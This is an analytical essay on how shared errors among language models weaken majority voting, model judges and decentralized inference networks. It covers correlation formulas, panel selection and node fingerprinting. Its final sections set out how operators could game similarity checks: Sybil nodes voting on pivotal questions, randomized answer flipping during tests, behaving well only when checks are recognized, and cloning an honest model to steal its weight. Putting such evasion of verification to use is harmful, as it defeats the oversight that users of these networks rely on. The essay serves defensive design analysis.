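Shared errors also distort scores when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used a judge model's own answers as the answer key. A judge used this way marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong if it got the question wrong itself.

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and grades other models against its own answers. A weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and wrong on everything else. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so the weaker model gains 12 points and scores 72. A stronger model is right on 90 questions, including all 80 that the judge got right. It gets no credit for the other ten, because the judge got them wrong, but it gains six points from shared mistakes and scores 86. The gap between the two models' scores is 14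 points, while the true gap is 30. Kim and colleagues found that judges in the real data also overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues tested judges in a more usual role by having nine models decide, without a reference answer, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

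The preference extended beyond a judge's own family. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for the nine judges. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher scores. Proving it would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability, which nobody has a good way to do.

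Fortytwo's ban on judging one's own answers therefore leaves room for favouritism even when no two nodes run the same model.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, published 5 October 2026) shows the effect on a vote among recent models. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote scored 84.3%. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, or 19 more correct answers.

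The models were right 74.6% of the time on average. If 15 voters with that accuracy had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. But among the models that got a given question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

Majority voting was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and almost ten points better than the average model, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't help is too strong. The vote would have helped a user who didn't know which model was best, though someone who had already tested the models on Colombian law would have done better to ask Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

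At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models choosing at random among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure shows that a correct answer was almost always available to choose. It does not show that any model had good grounds for that answer, so it does not establish the team's interpretation that the group collectively knew the answers.

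A few questions were also unfair or faulty. Two of the ten hardest referred to a government resolution that the models weren't given, another depended on a court ruling too recent for them to know, and one had an option that contradicted itself ("thirty percent (10%)"). Models can fail together on such questions without sharing a misconception about the law. But there are too few of these questions to explain the whole gap between the vote's result and the prediction that assumes independent errors.

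*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found a similar pattern in other panels. Majority voting beat the best member in only 9.98% of three-model panels, even though in every panel another member correctly answered some questions that the best one got wrong.

### A factor that every voter shares

Haifeng Li and Mo Hai give a mathematical account of this limit in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They assume that two things influence each vote: a factor common to the whole committee, such as a misleading feature of the question, and a factor specific to the voter. For voter *i*, these combine into a score:

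$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\, W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; \varepsilon_i$$

*W* is the shared factor, which takes one value per question, and $\varepsilon_i$ is each voter's own factor. Both are random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The latent correlation $\rho$ sets how much the shared factor matters. The voters are independent when $\rho = 0$ and always vote alike when $\rho = 1$.

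A voter is right if its score is below a cutoff. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal draw is below *x*, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be its inverse. If every voter is right with probability *p*, the cutoff is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is 0.84 for *p* = 0.8.

Now fix the question, so that *W* has some value *w*. The voters' remaining differences are independent, and each voter is right with probability

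$$q(w) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{\rho}\, w}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

In an unlimited committee, the share of correct votes equals $q(w)$ exactly, because the private factors average out. The majority is therefore wrong when $q(w)$ is below one half. This happens when the numerator is negative, or in other words when *w* is greater than $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{\rho}$. Since *W* is a standard normal draw, the probability of this is

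$$\text{error limit} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Adding voters removes only the errors that the models don't share. With *p* at 0.8 and $\rho$ at 0.6, a majority vote is wrong about 13.9% of the time even with an unlimited number of voters, compared with 20% for one model. Three independent voters of the same accuracy would be wrong 10.4% of the time.

| Latent correlation $\rho$ | Error limit if each model is right 70% of the time | 80% of the time | 90% of the time |
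|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.24 | 14.2% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.40 | 20.4% | 9.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.60 | 24.9% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.85 | 28.5% | 18.1% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10% |

When $\rho$ is 0, the formula reduces to Condorcet's theorem and the error disappears. The formula describes an idealized committee because it assumes that all voters are equally accurate and all pairs are equally correlated. Credit analysts use the same mathematics to model loans that default together in a downturn.

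### What the 28 models had in common

Li and Hai estimated the correlations from 174,384 votes. They used 20 downloadable models with between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters and eight commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to approve or reject 1,557 items of four kinds:

- factual claims, each with a sentence of evidence that supported or refuted it
- solutions to maths problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic error
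- short programs, 44% of them with a deliberately introduced bug
- answers to questions that invite a common misconception

Each model judged every item four times, once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7. It had to reply with a single word.

Repeated votes by one model were nearly identical, with a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three such votes reduced the average loss by only 0.001, so an operator who asks the same model three times in this way pays three times as much for almost no improvement.

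Downloadable models from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. Individual pairs varied widely, with 90% of them between about 0.24 and 0.85. If each model is right 80% of the time, adding voters cannot reduce the error rate of a majority vote below 21% of a single model's at a correlation of 0.24, or below 90% at 0.85. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular panel, which is a reason to choose models by their measured correlation.

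The estimates have weaknesses. The averages leave out models that approve or reject nearly everything, because their latent correlation with other models can't be estimated. Most of the estimated correlation tables also needed a mathematical adjustment before they could be used for predictions.

Choosing models from different families turned out to be a poor way to get independent errors. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference in error similarity between same-family and cross-family pairs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and found only a small difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families, had the most similar errors of all 36 pairs of models. Kim and colleagues did find that models from the same developer make more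 similar errors, but they had hundreds of models, enough to detect a small effect.

Studies disagree on whether models make more independent errors when they can reason before voting. When Li and Hai allowed this, the estimated correlation on items that deserved rejection fell among 11 downloadable models on all four tasks, although the drop on maths could be due to chance. Their data on commercial models were too sparse to tell. In Kohli's study, however, asking the nine judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

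### Larger panels and better thresholds

Li and Hai also tested whether their model could predict how real committees of three to nine voters would perform. They estimated accuracies and correlations from the odd-numbered items and predicted committee performance on the even-numbered ones. This version of the model allowed each voter to have its own accuracy and each pair its own correlation. Its predictions had an R² of 0.967, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.840 for the same model with all correlations set to zero.

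That figure is high partly because it pools easy and hard tasks, and any reasonable model would predict that committees do better on the easy ones. For a single task and a single assumption about costs, R² ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. The test items also came from the same four datasets as the training items, so the result doesn't show that correlations measured on one kind of task would carry over to another.

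Good predictions are useful because a committee doesn't have to decide by majority. It can require any number *k* of its *n* members to approve. A company that reviews code, for example, may prefer to reject ten good programs rather than accept one that damages its data. Li and Hai measure the loss of a rule as

$$\text{loss} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{good}) + \kappa\, P(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad})$$

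where $\kappa$ combines how common bad items are with how costly it is to accept one. A higher $\kappa$ calls for a stricter threshold. They tried five values from 0.25 to 4 and averaged the results.

| How the committee sets its threshold | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Always a simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold if errors were independent | 52.50 |
| Best threshold given the measured correlations | 50.77 |

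Choosing a better threshold cut the loss by 15.7%. About four fifths of this reduction came from accounting for costs and individual error rates, which doesn't require knowing the correlations. Adding the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but produced a much smaller gain. For committees of three votes from one model, the total reduction was only 2%.

Larger panels helped moderately. Li and Hai compared panels of three and 25 models, all voting at temperature 0. The average loss fell from 0.245 to 0.194 on factual claims, from 0.527 to 0.458 on code and from 0.522 to 0.467 on misconceptions. It rose from 0.895 to 0.921 on maths, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing. Adding voters can't help if they are no better than chance.

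The model also implies that nine approvals of a program can be weaker evidence of quality than eight approvals and one rejection, if the AI reviewers' errors are more strongly correlated on bad programs than on good ones. Complete agreement may mean that a feature of the program has misled all nine reviewers, and a single dissenting vote makes this less likely. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 sentence pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

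### The effective number of votes

A simpler statistic expresses the same problem as a number of voters. Suppose *N* voters are each right with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between any two voters' outcomes, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains a short derivation of the variance of the share of correct votes:

$$\text{variance} = p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}$$

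For *M* independent votes, the variance would be $p(1-p)/M$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

As *N* grows, this approaches but never exceeds $1/r$. The average *r* among Kohli's nine judges was 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not bring the total above 2.6. Five judges were worth 1.96 votes, so the last four added only 0.22 of a vote.

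Kohli estimates that human panels on the same questions were worth four to six votes. This comparison favors the humans, because he defined the correct answer as the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A misconception shared by most annotators would therefore have counted as correct.

The *r* in this formula is not the latent correlation $\rho$. The latent correlation links the hidden scores that lie behind the votes, while *r* links the outcomes, and it is smaller. With *p* at 0.8 and $\rho$ at 0.6, both of two voters are wrong on 9.9% of questions, compared with 4% if they were independent. This gives

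$$r = \frac{0.099 - 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 0.37$$

and a ceiling of 2.7 effective votes. Someone who put 0.6 into the formula by mistake would get 1.7. There is no fixed conversion between the two, because it depends on accuracy. At *p* = 0.5, for example, the same $\rho$ corresponds to an *r* of 0.41.

Correlation should also be measured on errors rather than votes, because two judges who are always right will always vote alike. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. The calculation compares how much the models' combined responses varied between packages with the variation expected from independent models. If those responses were votes rather than errors, it also counted correct agreement as dependence, and the true number would be higher.

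Even with a correct *r*, the effective number of votes measures how much the vote share fluctuates, not the panel's accuracy. An appendix to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula is exact for ordinary error rates only if all voters' errors have the same variance, as they do when the voters are equally accurate. On a panel of one excellent model and eight mediocre ones, the excellent model alone may be more accurate than the majority vote, whatever the formula gives.

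### When voting still helps

Voting can still help when models' errors are correlated, but it works best when the models that get a question wrong give different wrong answers. Suppose six of 15 models are right. If the other nine split evenly among three wrong options, the correct answer wins six votes to three. If eight of the nine choose the same wrong option, which is about as concentrated as in the Colombian law test, the correct answer loses eight votes to six. The models' accuracy is 40% in both cases.

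The same applies when one model answers a question many times. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues' measure of deceptiveness implies that the vote converges on the model's most common answer. Even if the model is right only 40% of the time, the correct answer will almost certainly win with enough repetitions, as long as no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, explain how repeated answers can be independent and correlated at the same time. For any one question, the answers don't influence each other. But the model finds some questions easy and others hard, so over a whole test its answers tend to be right together and wrong together. If questions differ greatly, there is little for a vote to correct. For questions with two options, Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that even unlimited repetitions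 can't change the model's average accuracy $\bar{p}$ by more than

$$2\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})(1-r)$$

With $\bar{p}$ at 0.8 and *r* at 0.9, the limit is 3.2 percentage points.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 downloadable models, which mostly had to answer before giving their reasons. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a single answer was right 34.3% of the time, and a vote among five answers was right 34.1% of the time. Yet at least one of 30 answers was right on 54.4% of the problems. When the models could see the other answers and revise their own twice, accuracy reached 61.9%, and one other participant helped as much as 29. Fortuna and Bertalanič think much of the gain came from letting the models reason before they committed to an answer.

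Averaging numerical estimates had the same limit. When models gave rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, about 87% of the squared error came from biases that a model repeated in every attempt. These biases don't cancel out, so averaging more attempts reduced the error by only about 6%. A team of five different models did estimate more accurately than any of its members, but on questions with a single right answer, mixed teams never beat their strongest member.

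A method that examines the models' reasoning can sometimes recover a correct answer that was outvoted. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* describes a system that finds the step where the models' arguments diverge and has another model compare the evidence on each side. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the system chose the right answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% of the time on a set of competition problems. Majority voting gets all such cases wrong, but they are only a small part of a test, so the average gain over all questions was about three percentage points. The judging model may also share the majority's mistake, and the developers had to train that model not to follow popular answers.

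### Why an attacker may need fewer Sybil nodes

Shared errors reduce the number of Sybil nodes an attacker needs to make a wrong answer win. Suppose 35 honest voters choose between two options. If they split 28 to 7 in favour of the right answer, the attacker needs 22 Sybil nodes to outvote them. If a shared misconception narrows the split to 20 to 15, the attacker needs only six. If 18 of the 35 make the same mistake, the wrong answer wins without any Sybil nodes.

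Li and Hai's formula for general thresholds makes it possible to calculate how often each situation occurs. Suppose an operator adds Sybil nodes equal to a fraction *a* of the honest voters, and they always vote for the wrong option. The right option then wins only if more than a share $\tau = (1+a)/2$ of the honest voters choose it. In a very large committee, the probability that the wrong option wins is

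$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}(\tau)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

The table assumes that each honest voter is right 80% of the time.

| Sybil nodes as a share of honest voters | Wrong option wins if errors are independent | Wrong option wins if $\rho$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 13.9% |
| 20% | 0% | 19.0% |
| 40% | 0% | 25.5% |
| 80% | 100% | 48.4% |

With independent errors, 80% of the honest votes are correct on every question, so an attacker changes no results until the Sybil nodes number 60% of the honest voters, and then wins every time. With shared errors, even a small group of Sybil nodes changes some results. But shared errors also make easy questions harder to attack, because almost all the honest models answer them correctly and the attacker needs more Sybil nodes than it would with independent errors. This is why Sybil nodes numbering 80% of the honest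 voters win only about half the time in the last row.

An attacker can do better than the average case, however, by choosing which questions to cheat on. The honest nodes probably run models that anyone can rent or download, so the attacker can put a question to the same models first and see how their answers split. It can then vote honestly where the panel is strong, which preserves its reputation, and cheat only where a few votes would decide the result. A safety estimate based on average accuracy would not account for this.

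On questions with more than two options, the attacker also benefits when honest voters make the same mistake. Suppose ten of 15 honest voters are right. If the five wrong votes are divided 2, 2 and 1, the attacker needs nine Sybil nodes to make a wrong answer win. If all five go to one option, six are enough. This helps only an attacker who wants that option to win, so someone promoting a product gains nothing from a shared misconception about something else.

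Sybil nodes that vote for a common wrong answer are also hard to detect, because their votes look like those of honest models. If that answer wins, a reputation system that rewards agreement, such as Fortytwo's, gives the Sybil nodes more weight.

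## Selecting and weighting models so that near-copies count less

Designers of a voting panel can reduce the damage from shared errors by choosing models that fail on different questions, or by giving models that fail together a smaller combined vote. Both methods require an estimate of how much a model adds to the ones already voting, which can't be determined from that model's accuracy alone.

Suppose a panel answers yes-or-no questions with three identical models that are right 75% of the time and two other models that are right 70% of the time. The other two err independently of the copies and of each other. With five equal votes, the copies always form a majority, so the panel is right 75% of the time. If the copies share one vote, the panel is right when the copies and at least one other model are right (0.75 × 0.91), or when the copies are wrong and both others are right (0.25 × 0.49).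 Together, these cases make the panel right 80.5% of the time.

Weighting each vote by accuracy would not fix this. For voters with independent errors, the best weight is $\log(p/(1-p))$, where *p* is the voter's accuracy. Each copy gets a weight of 1.10 and each of the other two models gets 0.85, so the three copies still outvote them, 3.30 to 1.69. The other two can overrule the copied model only if its vote is counted once.

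### Choosing each model for what it adds

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) studies which *k* models to consult when asking every model would cost too much. It proves that the *k* most accurate models are the best choice if errors are independent. When errors are correlated, the second-best model may mostly repeat the best one, so a weaker model with different errors may add more.

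They measure what a model adds in bits of information. Knowing the answer to a yes-or-no question for certain is worth 1 bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. The gain from adding model *j* to a panel *S* is

$$\Delta(j \mid S) = I(Y; X_j \mid X_S)$$

This is the information that the model's answer $X_j$ gives about the correct answer *Y* to someone who already knows the panel's answers $X_S$. The selection works as follows:

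1. Put questions with known answers to every available model.
2. Start the panel with the model whose answers are the most informative on their own.
3. Calculate the gain for each remaining model and add the one with the highest gain.
4. Repeat step 3 until the panel has *k* models.
5. For each possible pattern of votes, record which answer was correct more often, and return that answer whenever the pattern comes up again.

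In the five-model example, the method picks one copy and then both independent models:

| Place on the panel | Gain from a copy (75% accurate) | Gain from an independent model (70% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.189 bits | 0.119 bits |
| Second | 0 | 0.090 bits |
| Third | 0 | 0.078 bits |

Adding the second model doesn't by itself make the panel more accurate, because it can't outvote the better one. A method that added models only when they immediately raised accuracy would leave it out, and would never reach the 80.5% that all three achieve together.

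Turkmen and colleagues also split the gain into parts. If a model's errors are equally likely whichever answer is correct, then

$$\Delta(j \mid S) = I(Y; X_j) - I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S)$$

The first term measures how informative the model's answers are on their own, the second measures the overlap between its answers and the panel's, and the third measures the overlap between their errors. For a second copy, this gives 0.189 − 1 + 0.811 = 0.

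Shared errors have a plus sign because correlated errors can be informative. If a weak model fails on every question that a strong one gets wrong, and on some others too, the strong one is right whenever they disagree. A rule that only penalizes agreement does not use this information and can choose bad models because they are different.

### Gains on three datasets

The team tested the method on medical exam questions (MedMCQA), exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU) and film reviews (IMDB). They turned each exam question into one true and one false statement, and had the models classify each review as positive or negative. Each dataset had 12 or 13 candidate models. In each test, the team used 80% of the items to choose the panel and the other 20% to measure its error rate. The averages below cover 30 such tests per dataset.

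| Dataset and panel size | Best single model | Most accurate *k* models | Accuracy minus overlap | Full method | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, 5 models | 17.1% | 17.0% | 17.3% | 16.3% | 18.8% |
| MMLU, 6 models | 15.1% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14.1% | 17.1% |
| IMDB, 6 models | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.1% |

A fourth method, which ranked models by the first term alone, did about as well as choosing the most accurate ones.

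The gains are small. On MedMCQA, the full method got about 12 more of the 1,673 statements right than the five most accurate models did. That difference is about as large as the standard deviation between tests, and the published tables don't show how often the method did better on the same test items. The table also uses the panel sizes at which the method did best. With three models on IMDB, taking the most accurate ones gave a lower error rate than the full method, 3.4% compared with 3.6%.

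Part of the gain on MMLU also came from how the panels combined their votes. All the panels in the table look up vote patterns, as in step 5. When the six most accurate models used a plain majority vote instead, their error rate fell to 14.5%, which halved the new method's advantage.

The method's choices show it working as intended. In one run on MedMCQA, it first chose GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then chose Qwen3-235B, which was 77.4% accurate, over GPT-4o, which was 80.4% accurate. It then added Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rule that subtracts overlap but ignores shared errors chose Llama-3.1-8B second, even though that model was the least accurate of the 12.

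On all three datasets, using every model was worse than using the best one alone. Twelve models can produce 4,096 vote patterns, and MedMCQA provided only about 6,700 labelled statements to learn from, so many patterns were rare or missing. More labels would help with this but not with errors that all the models share. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if all models are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, even the best possible voting rule can't get below the error limit for majority voting. In that case, changing the weights doesn't help, and the only remedy is to use different models.

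### Why agreement is not enough

A network that reduces models' weights according to raw agreement can penalize an accurate, independent pair more than a less accurate pair that shares most of its errors. Two models that are each right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and err independently agree on 90.5% of them. Two models that are each right on 70% of the questions and both wrong on 24% agree on only 88%.

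Similarity therefore has to be measured on errors, and finding the errors requires questions with known answers. An open network rarely has these for the questions its users ask. The best weighting rule in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem because it requires each model's accuracy. The paper also proposes a rule that uses only correlations between answers, and reports that its methods consistently beat majority voting. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates the unknown correct answer together with the dependence among the judges, so that agreement due to a shared prompt or weakness counts for less.

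Methods that don't use labels need an assumption instead. If three voters always agree, they could be copies of one model that is right 75% of the time, or three models that are always right. Two other voters, each right 70% of the time, would each agree with the group 60% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. These agreement rates distinguish the cases only if the two voters are independent. An operator who controls all five voters can make the copies appear to be always right.

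### Comparing answers in the Gaia network

Gaia is a network in which people run language models on their own computers and offer them to the public. Its nodes form groups called domains, some with more than 1,000 nodes. Every node in a domain is supposed to run the same model with the same knowledge base (a collection of documents it can consult), so Gaia checks for nodes that differ from the others.

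In *Trust, but verify*, Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a node's answers reveal which model it runs. They set up one node each for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, and asked each node 20 factual questions, repeating every question for a total of 25 answers. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. The team then compared the distance between two nodes' average answers with the scatter of each node's own answers.

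The average distance was 0.156 between the two Gemma models and about 0.31 between Llama and either Gemma model. The paper reports these distances as 32 to 65 times the largest scatter within any model, but it also gives that scatter as 0.0062, which would make the ratios 25 to 51.

The ratios also compare unlike quantities, because the distance adds up differences over all 1,536 numbers while the scatter is an average per number. When both are measured over all 1,536 numbers, a typical answer from Gemma 2 27B, the most consistent model, was about 0.17 from that model's own average, slightly more than the distance between the two Gemma averages. Averaging 25 answers can still separate the models, but the ratios don't support the claim that an observer could easily tell which node wrote a single answer.

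In a second experiment, two nodes ran the same Gemma model with different knowledge bases, one about Paris and one about London. Their average answers were 0.086 apart. The method can detect a changed knowledge base, so a difference in answers doesn't prove that the model has changed.

The experiments didn't include two nodes that differed only in hardware, so they don't show how often the method would flag an honest node. Yuan and colleagues leave the effects of hardware, load and minor updates to further research. They propose that approved validators question the nodes repeatedly and flag outliers, which could be suspended or lose their stake. But if one operator ran 600 of 1,000 nodes on a cheaper model, the 400 honest nodes would be the outliers.

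### Same output, same model, same operator

Similar answers are weak evidence that two nodes run the same model, because different models can make the same mistakes. Different answers don't prove that the nodes run different models, either. *DiFR* cites a test in which Qwen-3-235B produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times, with settings that should remove randomness.

Asking the same question many times gives better evidence. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, and record how often it picks each one. Different models favour different options when they choose "at random". The test compares a suspect service with a trusted copy of the advertised model, using five prompts asked 50 times each. Among 16 models, it distinguished nearly all pairs,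 including models from the same family. For the four advertised models in the cost analysis, its average accuracy was above 99.5%, and each test cost less than five US cents.

Honest services count for little in that average because there were 15 impostors and only one genuine copy for each advertised model. The test aims for a false-alarm rate of 5%, so checking 1,000 honest nodes once each would wrongly flag about 50. The right model can also fail if its settings have changed, for example if it has a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives).

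Knowing for certain that two nodes run the same model wouldn't show that they have the same operator. In a Gaia domain, 1,000 strangers following the rules would give the same kind of answers as one person with 1,000 nodes. One operator can also run five unrelated models, which would pass every similarity test and still vote as a bloc when it matters. Fortytwo's mutual-support score can't show who owns a node either.

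Similarity can therefore justify a smaller weight for near-copies, but not a fine for running Sybil nodes.

### Operators who adapt

An operator who knows how a network measures similarity can try to get around the measure. Neither of the two main studies tested this. No one was trying to get Turkmen and colleagues' models selected, and Yuan and colleagues set up all their nodes themselves. The calculations below are therefore arguments about what could happen.

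An operator can make copies look different during the test. Suppose the operator of the three 75% copies reverses each copy's answer at random on 20% of the test questions. Each copy's measured accuracy falls to 65%, but the correlation between two copies' errors drops from 1 to 0.30, which is lower than the average among the nine honest judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The network would treat the copies as three weak but fairly independent voters. If it weights votes by measured accuracy, they have a combined weight of 1.86, against 1.69 for the two honest models. After the test, the operator can stop reversing answers, and the copies will then decide every vote.

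The operator may also recognize a test and behave well only then. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses paid services that substitute one model for another, including those that evade benchmarks or mix models randomly, but it does not cover voting. Miao and colleagues also allow for a service that spots their questions, but they only simulated mixing and assumed that substitution was equally likely for every question. That assumption could fail, because a service would easily notice fifty requests to pick a colour and could treat them differently.

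*VeriLLM* (2025) claims that nodes in its system can't distinguish checks from live requests. If that is true, a node can't save money by using a cheaper model only for live requests. But an operator who wants to change a few valuable answers doesn't need to recognize the checks. If the operator changes one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 250 has only a 22% chance of including a changed answer.

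Finally, an operator can copy an honest model to take away its weight. Suppose three honest models, one 75% accurate and two 70% accurate, vote on a yes-or-no question. The operator adds four nodes that match the 75% model on every test question, which is easy if anyone can download that model. All four then vote for the wrong answer on the question the operator cares about.

| How the network counts the votes | Chance that the right answer wins |
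|---|---|
| No attacker | 80.5% |
| Seven equal votes | 0% |
| The 75% model and its four copies share one vote | 49.0% |
| The attacker's four nodes share one vote, separate from the honest model's | 58.6% |

Having the five matching nodes share one vote is far better than counting all seven nodes equally, but the honest model among the five keeps only a fifth of its vote and the attacker gets the rest. Achieving the result in the last row would require knowing which of the five the attacker owns.

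If pay follows voting weight, the honest operator also loses 80% of its income. It could recover that income by switching to a worse model that nobody else runs.
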